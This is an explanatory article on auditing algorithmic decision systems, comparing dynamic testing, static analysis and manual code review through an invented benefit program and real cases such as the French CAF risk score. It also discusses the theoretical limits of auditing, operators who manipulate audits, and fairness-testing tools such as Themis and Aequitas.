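# Auditing Algorithmic Decision Systems: How Dynamic Testing, Static Analysis and Code Review Reveal Ethically Relevant Behaviour

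## What an audit of decision software looks for, and the three ways of looking

Software decides, or helps officials and managers decide, who gets benefits, job interviews and loans. An audit of such software is a structured check of whether it treats people as it should. Auditors judge the software against audit criteria, which can be a law, a technical standard, an organisation's own policy or a claim published by the software's maker. Computer scientists have studied how to ensure that programs meet standards of function and reliability since the 1970s (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*). Audits for discrimination and other ethical failings are more recent. In 2014, Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed "auditing algorithms" as a way to look for such failings.

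An auditor can run the program and examine what it does (dynamic testing), use a tool that derives facts from the code without running it (static analysis), or have people read the code and compare it with what the system ought to do (manual code review). Which method finds a given fault depends a good deal on where the fault came from.

### Where a wrong can enter

An auditor has to examine more than the program. Mökander and colleagues adopt a definition of a decision system from the research group AlgorithmWatch. It covers a model of how to decide, the code that makes the model computable, the data the code takes in, and the whole environment in which people use the system. Problems can start in any of these parts, or earlier, in the policy that the system carries out.

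A policy can be wrong before anyone writes code to carry it out. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, points out that calling a computer system "correct" can mean either that it follows the rules people set for it or that those rules are the right ones. A program that carries out a harsh rule without error is correct only in the first sense, which is the engineer's.

Someone then has to translate the policy into code. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) observe in *Accountable Algorithms* that statutes are often vague, sometimes on purpose, while programs are exact. Whoever writes the program therefore settles questions that the legislature left open. Mökander and colleagues, drawing on work by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, hold that most serious errors in decision systems come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes.

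Sound code can also produce wrong results from bad data. In August 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), scaled up a scheme that used Home Office travel records to look for people who claimed child benefit while living abroad. It opened an initial 23,794 enquiries, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRCs use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The records included airline bookings that nobody had used, so even a sensible rule, such as looking for a departure without a return, could flag a family that never flew. HMRC wrongly suspended payments to more than 17,000 families, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

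Many systems use a learned model, a decision rule that the makers fit to past data with a statistical method instead of writing it by hand. The French family benefit funds, the CAF, use one to choose which recipients to check. *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries*, an analysis by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, covers the code of two versions in use between 2010 and 2018. Every month, the funds recalculated a score between zero and one for each recipient from some forty parameters. Low income, unemployment and high rent relative to income all raised the score. The group found no parameter for single mothers, but in its simulations single parents, most of whom are women, got higher scores. This was partly because the model counted the months that the heads of a household had worked in a year, which can reach 24 for a couple but only 12 for a single parent. An input that stands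 in for a protected attribute because the two are correlated is called a proxy.

La Quadrature du Net goes further and argues that no choice of parameters could fix the problem, because the funds built the score to find overpayments, and overpayments are concentrated among people on benefits with complicated rules. If that is right, the fault originated in the policy and the model reproduces it.

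What people do with the output matters too. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), from the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, calls the whole process around a system, including any human review, the "decision architecture". Cnaf, the national body above the French funds, stresses in a press file on its newest model, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), that a human decides on each check and that the model selects fewer than 1% of all checks. Most checks are automatic comparisons of records, and the model selects 6.5% of the 2.5 million that inspectors carry out themselves. Whether human review protects anybody depends on how often inspectors depart from the score, which can't be learned from reading the code.

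How discrimination enters a decision system can decide a lawsuit, because a defendant's best argument against one type of claim can be useless, or even damaging, against another. Edwin Eboigbe, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), distinguishes three sources of discrimination and assigns each to a different legal category. A discriminatory rule that someone deliberately wrote into the code falls under disparate treatment (treating people worse because of a protected attribute). A pattern that the system learned from skewed training data falls under disparate impact (a neutral-looking practice that burdens one group more). A design choice that nobody tested for discrimination falls under a duty to investigate that courts have barely developed.

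### A small benefit program with three faults

Take an invented benefit office. The law grants a benefit to anyone with a monthly income below 1,200. The office's program works like this:

```
if permit type is B and income = 0:   refuse
otherwise:
    start with 0 points
    if income < 1200:                 add 2
    if the applicant has children:    add 1
    if recent moves >= 3:             subtract 1
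    if points >= 2:                   grant
    otherwise:                        refuse
```

The income comes from a register, and the register also records missing values as 9,999.

The program decides correctly for most people. An applicant who earns 800 and has neither children nor recent moves gets 2 points and receives the benefit. A parent who earns 1,500 gets 1 point and does not receive it. Nobody with a recorded income of 1,200 or more can reach 2 points, so if the register is accurate, every error is a wrongful refusal.

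The moves rule causes some of them. Moving house does not affect entitlement under the law, yet a childless applicant who earns 800 and has moved three times gets 1 point and no benefit. A parent in the same position still has 2 points and keeps the benefit. Under the permit rule, the program refuses holders of permit type B who have no income, although a holder who earns 1 can qualify. The missing values cause the program to treat people for whom the register has no data as high earners, so it refuses them all, however poor they are.

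The moves rule has a real counterpart in the French score of 2010 to 2018, which treated moving house as a risk factor. La Quadrature du Net explains that a move had no practical effect on a well-off recipient, whose score started near zero, but could be enough to trigger a check on someone on the minimum income, whose score was already close to the threshold. The penalty applied to everyone, but in practice it hurt people whom the other parameters had already brought close to the threshold. The invented rule hurts childless applicants and spares parents in the same way.

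### From an ethical demand to a checkable property

An auditor can test a program for fairness only after turning that demand into a property that the program either has or lacks. In software engineering, this property is usually an invariant, a statement about a program that holds for every input. Kroll and colleagues describe a program's specification as the invariants it ought to have. Some ethical demands can be written as invariants with little loss, but others become statistics about groups, and people can reasonably disagree about which measure to use.

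Equal treatment is one of the easy properties. It can mean that two applicants who differ only in permit type get the same decision. If D(x, p) is the decision for a person with circumstances x and permit type p, the property is D(x, A) = D(x, B) for every x. A single counterexample refutes it. The benefit program violates it because a person with no income, no children and no moves gets the benefit with permit A but not with permit B.

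Equal outcomes is a property of groups, commonly measured by the impact ratio, which is the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most selected group. A US guideline for employment decisions, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. Suppose 100 applicants under 30 and 100 older applicants all have incomes below 1,200, and 30 of the younger group but 10 of the older group are childless and have moved at least three times. If no other fault affects the results, the program grants the benefit to 70 younger and 90 older applicants, so the impact ratio is 70/90, or about 0.78. The program has no input for age, but the number of moves acts as a proxy for it.

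Permitted use of data concerns what happens inside the program. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that may collect applicants' gender for statistics but may not use it to screen them. If the invented office collects addresses only to send letters, the property is that the calculation of the decision does not use them. The moves rule violates this property even for parents, who receive the benefit anyway.

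Cnaf left nationality, gender, address and place of residence out of the newest French model, and it published the variables, their weights and the formula, so outsiders can verify the omission. SAF's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a statement by a lawyers' union for a coalition that has taken Cnaf to court, welcomes the publication but calls it insufficient. It cites an internal Cnaf study from 2025 that, according to the coalition, acknowledged discriminatory effects of the algorithm. Both sides can be right, because leaving out gender can satisfy a rule about permitted data without ensuring equal outcomes when income and employment remain in the score.

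To be faithful to the law here, the program must grant the benefit if and only if the applicant's true income is below 1,200. All three faults break this property. An auditor who writes "recorded income" instead of "true income" will still catch the moves rule and the permit rule, but will miss the fault with missing values, because a recorded income of 9,999 is not below 1,200.

Kroll and colleagues use the term "procedural regularity" for consistency between cases, meaning that the office decides every case under the same announced rules. An auditor can check this by rerunning past cases through the announced version of the program and comparing the results with the decisions on file, provided the file holds everything the program used. If the program seeds its random numbers from the clock, for example, the file must also record the time. The benefit program passes this test because it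 refuses every childless frequent mover, though Kroll and colleagues concede that consistent rules need not be good ones. They still put this property first, because it makes little sense to examine a program for fairness if nobody can establish that it made the decisions.

### The three methods

Kroll and colleagues divide the ways of examining software into dynamic methods, which run the program, and static methods, which examine the code without running it. Their static methods include both automated tools and human reading, but these are worth treating separately because they catch different things. In *Static Analysis*, a university lecture, Bernstein uses the term only for automated review of a program before it runs. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum likewise lists static code analysis and detailed manual review by experts as separate techniques.

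Dynamic testing means running a program and examining what it does. The auditor can observe the system on real cases or choose the inputs, which is more powerful. Both approaches need an oracle, a rule for deciding whether an output is right or wrong. For the benefit program, the law provides one. Where nobody knows the right answer, a paired test can help: the tester submits two inputs that differ in one respect and sees whether the outcome changes. For example, the program grants the benefit to a childless applicant who earns 800 and has moved twice recently, but refuses it if the same applicant has moved three times. Dynamic testing is the method most likely to find the moves rule, because any pair of this kind exposes it at any income below 1,200 (with permit B, at any income from 1 up).

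The same technique can easily miss the permit rule, which applies only when income is exactly 0. A tester who compares permit A with permit B at an income of 800, 400 or even 1 sees no difference.

Static analysis uses a tool to derive facts about a program from its code, without running it. The tool can, for example, list the program's paths. A path is one route through the program's conditions, and all inputs that meet those conditions in the same way take it. The benefit program has nine paths. The permit rule is one, and the three yes-or-no conditions after it (income, children, moves) combine into eight more. The tool can then pick out the paths that refuse a person with a recorded income below 1,200. There are two, the permit rule and the moves rule. The tool finds the permit rule however few applicants take that path, so static analysis is the method most likely to catch this fault.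 The list also helps the tester because, as Kroll and colleagues note, one test can stand for every input on a path if they all produce the same behaviour.

In manual code review, people read source code and compare it with what the system is meant to do. MIT's *6.005 — Software Construction*, a set of course notes, likens it to having someone else proofread an essay. The comparison is apt because a good proofreader knows the subject as well as the spelling, and the missing values call for that kind of knowledge. The register records a missing income as 9,999, a number that appears nowhere in the code. A tester who enters 9,999 sees a refusal, which is correct for someone who earns that amount, and a tool that traces the path would not flag an error either. But a reviewer who knows how the register marks missing values can notice that no line of the program handles them. Review is the most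 likely way to find this fault, though an auditor who observes real cases might also wonder why so many refused applicants earn exactly the same amount.

### How much the auditor can see

An auditor's choice of method depends on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor only submit inputs and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the system's internals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs. White-box access gives the auditor the whole system, including, for a learned model, the weights, which are the numbers set by training. Outside-the-box access covers material and information beyond the system itself, including documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own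 test results.

Casper and colleagues class source code as outside-the-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts it as part of white-box access. The second usage is more natural for a program like the benefit office's, where the code is the decision rule. An auditor with black-box access to that program could find the moves rule, but would probably need the code to find the permit rule and the register's documentation to find the missing values.

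The claims of these two papers are mostly compatible, though their titles suggest otherwise. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should have. It argues that the evidence comes from the system under audit itself, that the method works whatever is inside the system, and that queries are easy to repeat. Casper and colleagues argue that this minimum is not enough. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs for just those cases. They also want auditors to report what access they had, since nobody can interpret a clean result without knowing that.

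### Kinds of audit and of auditor

Audits also differ in their subject. Mökander and colleagues distinguish functionality audits, which examine the rationale behind decisions, code audits, which review the source code, and impact audits, which investigate the types, severity and prevalence of the outputs' effects. At the benefit office, a functionality audit would examine the reason for counting a house move against anyone, and an impact audit would count the people who lost their benefit because of the rule. Impact audits rely mainly on dynamic testing, and code audits on static analysis and code review, but this correspondence is only approximate.

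The auditor may be an internal team, an outside firm, a regulator, or an uninvited researcher or journalist. Mökander and Axente (2021) contrast external audits of a system's actual impact with internal audits of the engineering process. They add that even an internal auditor must work independently of the regular chain of command. Outsiders usually have less access, though the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum notes that regulators may obtain more than private auditors or academics. It suggests that regulators could test outputs as a first step before a technical audit.

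The EU's AI Act requires a similar order for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, supervisory authorities are entitled to the documentation and the data sets used in development. To see the source code, they must make a reasoned request and show that they need it to assess conformity and that they have exhausted testing and checks based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

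## Theory: what running or reading a program can establish

How much testing can establish about a program, and how much more can be learned from its code, is partly a mathematical question. Kroll and colleagues use the mathematics to argue against a proposal popular among legal scholars to make decision systems accountable by publishing their code. They argue that publication is often unnecessary, because cryptography can be used to prove facts about a program that stays secret, and often insufficient, because an outsider can't learn everything that matters by reading or running a finished program. They advise organisations to design systems from the start so that they can be checked.

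### What tests and code leave open

Testers can try every possible input only if a program has relatively few. The benefit program has 400,000, given two permit types, whole-number incomes from 0 to 9,999, children or none, and at most nine moves, and a computer could try them all in moments. Larger systems have too many inputs for this. If each of the forty or so parameters in the old French score could take only two values, there would still be about 1.1 trillion combinations. Testers therefore try a small fraction, and a result for one input guarantees nothing about similar inputs, as the permit rule shows.

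A tester who finds a difference may not know why it occurs. Kroll and colleagues mention three possibilities: the programmer wrote a special case, the two inputs fall into different categories for some ordinary reason, or the rule is very sensitive to small changes. These can look the same from outside, even where the law treats them differently.

Reading code is better than running it for finding out why a program produced a result, but the code doesn't describe the environment the program runs in. A call to a shared library can behave differently after an update to that library. Some programs behave differently depending on the time of day or the other software on the machine. If the system uses a learned model, the source code shows the training method but not the resulting decision rule. Readers also miss flaws, such as the Heartbleed security bug, which remained in public code for two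 years.

### Rice's theorem

Kroll and colleagues add a limit that no amount of time or care can remove. In 1953 H. G. Rice published what is now called Rice's theorem: for any nontrivial property of behaviour, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it. A property of behaviour depends only on what a program does with each input, not on how someone wrote it, and is nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

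The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a tester could do it, a programmer could write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses the tester to check whether that program would finish when given its own text. The second program then does the opposite, running forever if the result is yes and stopping if it is no. When the second program is given its own text, the tester's result is wrong either way, so the tester cannot exist.

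To get from there to Rice's theorem, take the property "grants the benefit to everyone with a recorded income below 1,200", and suppose that someone had a checker that was right about this property for every program. Pick any program Q and any input y, and write a new program:

```
run Q on input y and ignore the result
if income < 1200:   grant
otherwise:          refuse
```

If Q finishes on y, the new program goes on to its second line and has the property. If Q runs forever, the new program never grants anybody anything, so it lacks the property. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether Q finishes, and Turing showed that nothing can reveal this in every case. The same argument works for other properties if the last two lines are replaced with a program that has the property in question. (If a program that runs forever already has the property, use a program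 that lacks it.)

The theorem shows that no single checker can be right about all programs, but an auditor may still be able to get a correct answer about a particular one. The benefit program, for example, has no loops, so every run ends after a few steps and anyone can follow all of them. Tools for larger programs can avoid the theorem's limit by handling only certain kinds of program or by sometimes returning "don't know".

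Kroll and colleagues accept that tests can establish particular invariants for restricted classes of programs. But they also write that observers can never be certain of a property unless somebody designed the system to guarantee it, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. An auditor can find out exactly what the benefit program does, even though nobody designed it to be audited. Their advice to design systems so that they can be checked is still sensible, because most real programs are much harder to follow than this one.

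### The arithmetic of random tests

Suppose one applicant in 2,000 holds permit B and has no income. The probability that 1,000 tests on randomly chosen applicants all miss the permit rule is (1,999/2,000)^1,000, or about 61%. Reducing that probability below 5% takes nearly 6,000 tests.

A run of tests without failures puts an upper limit on how common failures are likely to be. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A thousand clean tests therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%. In an office that decides 200,000 applications a year, that still allows for about 600 wrong decisions, more than the 100 that the permit rule would produce.

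Both calculations assume that the tester can recognise a wrong decision and draws cases at random from real applicants. Tests with made-up applicants can be much less likely to expose a fault. A tester who picks whole-number incomes from 0 to 9,999 with equal probability and tosses a coin for the permit type will trigger the permit rule only once in 20,000 tests on average.

Comparing groups takes a lot of data too. Say one group has a selection rate of 50% and another 40%, which gives an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (statisticians call this 80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

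n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, a gap half as wide, 50% against 45%, needs about 1,560 people per group. The gap between younger and older applicants in the invented office, 70% against 90%, needs only 59.

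Paired tests avoid most of this arithmetic, because a single pair can prove unequal treatment if the program always gives the same answer to the same input. Finding such a pair is difficult, but reading the code helps.

### Nine tests in place of 400,000

The benefit program has nine paths. The code shows that the points depend only on which conditions the applicant meets, so everyone on the same path gets the same decision and one test per path is enough. In the table, every applicant except the one in the top row holds permit A.

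| Test applicant | Points | Program | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit B, income 0 | none | refuse | grant |
| Income 800, children, no moves | 3 | grant | grant |
| Income 800, children, 3 moves | 2 | grant | grant |
| Income 800, no children, no moves | 2 | grant | grant |
| Income 800, no children, 3 moves | 1 | refuse | grant |
| Income 1,500, children, no moves | 1 | refuse | refuse |
| Income 1,500, children, 3 moves | 0 | refuse | refuse |
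| Income 1,500, no children, no moves | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| Income 1,500, no children, 3 moves | −1 | refuse | refuse |

These nine tests establish what the code does with all 400,000 inputs, and they reveal both the permit rule and the moves rule. A careful reader could work out the nine results on paper, but running the tests is worth the small effort because it checks that the installed program behaves like the written code.

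The method works only if the code analysis shows that all inputs on a path get the same result. If the program calculated an amount, such as 30% of income, a single test at an income of 800 could not distinguish that formula from a flat payment of 240. Each additional yes-or-no condition can double the number of paths, so twenty conditions can produce more than a million, and loops can add more.

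The nine tests also fail to detect missing values. Suppose two offices run this program. In one office's register, an income of 9,999 always means that the person earns 9,999, while in the other's it means that the register has no data. The code and all 400,000 results are identical, but only the second office refuses poor people because their records are incomplete. An auditor who examines only the program, however thoroughly, can't tell the two offices apart.

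### Operators who know about the audit

The reasoning so far assumes that the system treats an auditor like anyone else. Volkswagen's engine software, designed to defeat emissions tests, is a well-known reason to doubt that. Regulators often have to announce their audits, and an operator who recognises the auditor's queries can give false answers only to those.

An operator may need to falsify very few answers to mislead an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) studies audits of the gap between two groups' selection rates. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by one divided by the number of people from that group in the audit. If 400 queries are split evenly between the groups, an operator can therefore hide an excess gap of 0.01 by changing two answers. In the invented office, with 100 applicants in each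 age group, changing ten refusals of younger people to grants would reduce the gap from 0.20 to 0.10.

Godinot and colleagues also recount a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public advertisement library for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up.

An auditor can check for falsified answers by planting queries whose true answers are already known, perhaps because someone submitted the same cases earlier as an ordinary customer. If the operator falsifies m of n answers and cannot recognise the k planted queries, the chance of catching at least one false answer is 1 − (1 − m/n)^k. With two false answers among 400 and 20 planted queries, that is only about 10%. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose making the operator answer a much larger set of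 queries, from which the auditor collects only some answers, using a cryptographic method that hides which ones from the operator. An operator who wants to look fair must then falsify many more answers, so the planted queries are more likely to catch one.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with a single interface to the system and no independent source of answers cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold, so the audit assesses only the interface and not the platform behind it.

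Prior knowledge of the right answers can help if the auditor keeps it private. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove that an operator who knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can always choose answers that are both plausible and apparently fair. They also simulated audits in which the auditor secretly held correctly labelled cases and became suspicious if the operator got too many of them wrong. On an easy task, recognising whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling, the unfairness an operator could hide fell towards zero as the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 cases. On the harder tasks, including predicting from census data whether someone had a job, the operator could still hide some unfairness even in the largest audits.

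Honest models also make mistakes on hard tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate those mistakes, and a dishonest operator can go undetected by staying within that tolerance. Hiring and lending probably resemble the harder tasks, since nobody knows for certain who will do well in a job or repay a loan.

Operators can also answer every query honestly and then change the model, as long as it still gives the answers the auditor has on file. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the operator's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing queries protects the auditor better than random sampling. Even that protection is weak. The gap between two groups can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2, and auditing 10% of each group reduces the range still open to the operator only to 1.8. In the paper's experiments,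 simple linear models left the operator much less room to change the gap on the two larger datasets, which is an argument for preferring simple models where they work well enough.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate in *Fairness Auditing* that the gap can widen by at least (N − B)/s after an audit, even if the auditor chooses the cases as well as possible. N is the number of people whose decisions the operator could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number of cases in the audit and s is the size of the larger group. In the invented office, the operator could reverse the grants of 70 younger applicants and the refusals of 10 older ones, so N is 80. If the auditor checks 40 of the 200 applicants, the gap can still grow by (80 − 40)/100, from 0.20 to 0.60.

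These are worst cases, because the bound assumes an operator who can deploy any rule and wants the widest possible gap, which is an unlikely aim for a benefit office. The classifiers in Verma and colleagues' experiments drifted less than the bound allows, and the theory doesn't estimate how often operators cheat. It does show that when a black-box test finds no problem, this is weak evidence about an operator with something to hide.

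### Proving which program ran

Such tricks are unlikely to fool an auditor who has read the benefit program, provided the office runs the same program that the auditor read. The program in use can differ from the one audited without anyone intending fraud. Many US jurisdictions allow only certified voting software in polling places, but Kroll and colleagues report that officials have in many cases used updated, uncertified versions because they wanted new functions or bug fixes. Logs of what the program did don't solve this problem, because they are ordinary files that someone can rewrite.

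Kroll and colleagues recommend cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The office computes a short string from its program and publishes it, for example in a newspaper. Nobody can work out the program from the string, and the office cannot later produce a different program that matches it. If a court demands the program, the office hands it over with an opening key, and anyone can check both against the published string. A commitment alone does not stop the office from committing to nonsense or destroying the key, and the public would learn of this only when someone tried to open the commitment.

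A zero-knowledge proof deals with that problem by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For each case, the office publishes commitments to the program, the applicant's data and the decision, and proves that the program gives that decision when applied to that data. Applicants can check the proof without seeing the program, and they can compare commitments with one another to confirm that the office used the same program for all of them. An operator can also prove some properties of a secret program this way, for instance that a credit score would stay the same if the applicant's gender were reversed.

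An office that selects people for inspection by lottery could repeat the draw until it likes the outcome, and every outcome would look legitimate. Kroll and colleagues suggest computing all the random numbers from one recorded starting value, the seed, so that anyone who later learns it can replay the draw. They also suggest making sure that the office does not control the seed, for example by combining a number that the applicant writes on the form with one that the office committed to long before.

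Researchers have since built such tools for learned models. With *FairProof* (2024), an organisation commits publicly to its model's weights, which forces it to use the same model for every prediction. Customers can verify a certificate of how fair the model is for inputs like theirs. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) also has clients make commitments, so that the operator cannot alter recorded queries before an audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how an insurer could commit to a model during an audit and then prove, for each later claim, that the committed model made the decision. A certificate holds beyond the audit data only if those data are fresh and independent of the model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) considered such cryptographic schemes intrusive and technically restrictive,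 and noted that they had not yet been adopted.

### Kim's case for auditing outcomes

All these proofs concern only the program and the data it received. If the register supplies 9,999 for a poor applicant whose income nobody recorded, the office can prove that it applied its announced program to that number, even though the applicant still gets no benefit.

The law professor Pauline Kim makes this point more broadly in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), a reply to Kroll and colleagues. She argues that the causes of bias often lie outside the code, in skewed data, badly chosen targets or the way a workplace treats people. Good design therefore can't guarantee fair results, and someone has to check what happens to each group.

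One of Kim's examples is a hiring model that wrongly rates women as weak candidates. Kroll and colleagues had suggested hiring some low-rated candidates at random and correcting the model if they do better than predicted. Kim replies that this works only if the employer measures their performance fairly. If prejudiced supervisors write the evaluations, or harassment holds women back at work, the new data will repeat the old bias. She raises a similar objection to the rule that a system should treat similar people similarly. Someone has to measure how similar two candidates are, and a score for "leadership" can contain the same prejudice as the decision it is used to make.

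Kim concedes that outcomes alone do not show when or how discrimination arose. Comparing outcomes can also miss a fault altogether. A comparison of refusal rates could reveal a fault at the benefit office if missing incomes are more common among recent arrivals to the country and each group has enough applicants. But if missing incomes are equally common in every group, the comparison will show no difference, even though the office is refusing people who qualify. An operator can also falsify the answers it gives an auditor, so Kim's audits are more convincing when they use decisions that the operator cryptographically committed to at the time.

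The two sides also disagree about whether US law lets an employer act on what an outcome audit finds. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven had racially discriminated by discarding the results of a promotion exam because virtually all the promotions would have gone to white firefighters. Kroll and colleagues concluded that the law may bar users of algorithms from correcting for discrimination after the fact, which strengthened their case for designing the algorithms properly from the start.

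Kim considers this a misreading because New Haven took an opportunity away from identifiable people who had studied for the exam under rules the city had announced, while an employer who changes a hiring model for future applicants does not. She cites *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), in which a federal appeals court rejected a white officer's claim that Buffalo had discriminated against him by adopting a new promotion exam, even though the city had acted partly to avoid lawsuits from minority officers.

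## Experiments on dynamic testing for unfair and unethical outputs

To test dynamically whether a decision system treats people fairly, a tester chooses inputs, runs the system on them and compares the outputs with an oracle. Computers can do the first two steps very quickly. The third is harder because for many decisions nobody knows the right answers, which software engineers call the oracle problem. The law determines who should get the invented benefit, for example, but not which forty of two hundred applicants deserve a job interview. The tester also has to choose a measure of fairness first, and *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) points out that the relevant measure can differ between fields.

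### Testing without the right answers

A paired test compares a system's outputs for two applicants who differ only in gender. The tester doesn't need to know whether either applicant deserves a loan, only that the answer shouldn't depend on gender. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes the equality of the two outputs as the oracle. If the outputs differ, at least one is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

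A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change when the input changes in a certain way. The paired test is the simplest case, where the output should not change at all. For the benefit program, a tester could use the relation "if income rises and nothing else changes, a refusal must not become a grant". The tester doesn't need to know about the 1,200 limit, only that the benefit is for people with low incomes. The permit rule breaks this relation, because the program refuses a childless holder of permit B who has no income and has not moved, but grants the benefit if that person earns 1.

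Testers also use such relations on language models. *GenFair* (2025) starts from a prompt that mentions attributes such as sex, race or age, then removes, negates or replaces them and compares the responses. This takes more judgement than comparing a grant with a refusal, because two harmless answers can be worded differently.

Both kinds of test miss errors that affect both outputs in a pair equally. For example, the benefit program refuses any applicant whose missing income appears as 9,999, regardless of permit type, number of moves or family situation. Changing one of those attributes doesn't change the output, so the tests detect no error, even if the applicant is poor and the refusal is wrong.

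### A paired test on the benefit program

Suppose a tester suspects that the program penalises people for moving house. The tester runs the program on four applicants with permit A, first with no recent moves and then with three.

| Applicant | Points, 0 moves | Points, 3 moves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 800, no children | 2 | 1 | grant becomes refusal |
| Income 800, children | 3 | 2 | grant both times |
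| Income 1,500, no children | 0 | −1 | refusal both times |
| Income 1,500, children | 1 | 0 | refusal both times |

Everyone loses a point, but only the childless applicant with a low income falls below the two points needed for a grant. A tester who tried only parents, or only people with higher incomes, would conclude that moving house made no difference. The result is the same with permit B, except at an income of 0, where the permit rule changes it.

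Galhotra and colleagues turn this kind of test into a measure called the causal discrimination score, which is the share of all possible inputs for which changing the attribute changes the outcome. When the attribute is a recent move, the benefit program's score is 23,990 out of 400,000, or about 6%.

They contrast it with a group score, which is the gap between the highest and lowest rates of favourable outcomes among groups. If a lender gave loans to the richest 30% of one racial group and a random 30% of another, the group score would be zero even though the lender treated the two groups differently.

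### From random tests to directed search

Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, a tool that estimates both scores. For the causal score, it generates an applicant at random, tries the other values of the sensitive attribute and records whether the output changes. It repeats this until the margin of error is small enough. The researchers ran Themis on 20 classifiers that predicted whether someone in US census data earned more than $50,000 or whether someone in German bank data was a good credit risk. Twelve came from methods designed to avoid discrimination.

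One of those twelve, a decision tree trained not to discriminate by gender, had a group score of only 0.52% for gender but a causal score of 11.27%. Men and women did about equally well overall, but changing the gender changed the prediction for roughly one random input in nine. This can happen when a model favours men in some circumstances and women in others. The same tree, which was not trained to avoid racial discrimination, had a causal score of 38.40% for race.

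However, small differences between the two scores mean little. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the group score can never exceed the causal score when both are computed over all possible inputs. Yet their estimates for one classifier are 8.90% for the group score and 7.20% for the causal score, probably because of sampling error.

Random search is also slow when discriminatory inputs are rare. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey that shares its title with the Themis paper, attributes later researchers' move to directed search to this problem. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presents an early example, a tool called Aequitas, which is based on the idea that discriminatory inputs tend to lie close together. Most learned models give similar outputs for similar inputs, so if changing one applicant's gender changes the outcome, it will probably also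 do so for an otherwise identical applicant who is a year older.

Like Themis, Aequitas starts by generating random applicants, testing each with every value of a sensitive attribute such as gender, and keeping those for whom the output changes. It then explores around each one by picking another attribute, such as age, raising or lowering it by one, and testing the new applicant in the same way. At first it picks attributes and directions with equal probability. In the most advanced version, each success makes the tool slightly more likely to pick the same attribute and direction again, and each failure makes it less likely to pick that direction.

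Udeshi and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on about 32,000 US census records to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The table shows the share of generated inputs that were discriminatory. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary, and a random forest combines many decision trees.

| Classifier | Random search | Aequitas |
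|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 3.45% | 70.32% |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 0.18% | 1.22% |
| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.90% |
| Decision tree | 0.49% | 6.65% |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 34.98% |
| Forest and tree combined | 8.23% | 37.90% |

On average, Aequitas did 9.6 times as well as random search. It also took about three and a half minutes, instead of an hour and forty minutes, to find 10,000 discriminatory inputs for the neural network.

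The figures in the random column estimate the share of possible inputs on which a classifier discriminates, while those in the Aequitas column depend on how well the tool concentrates its search. The "fair" classifier therefore discriminated on about 3% of possible inputs, not 70%.

Aequitas would do well on the moves rule in the benefit program, because a childless applicant who earns 799 or 801 has the same problem as one who earns 800. It would do badly on the permit rule, which stops applying when income rises from 0 to 1. The first, random stage would have to find that rule by chance, and 1,000 random applicants would miss it about 94% of the time. Tools that rely on nearby inputs producing similar outputs suit learned models better than hand-written special cases.

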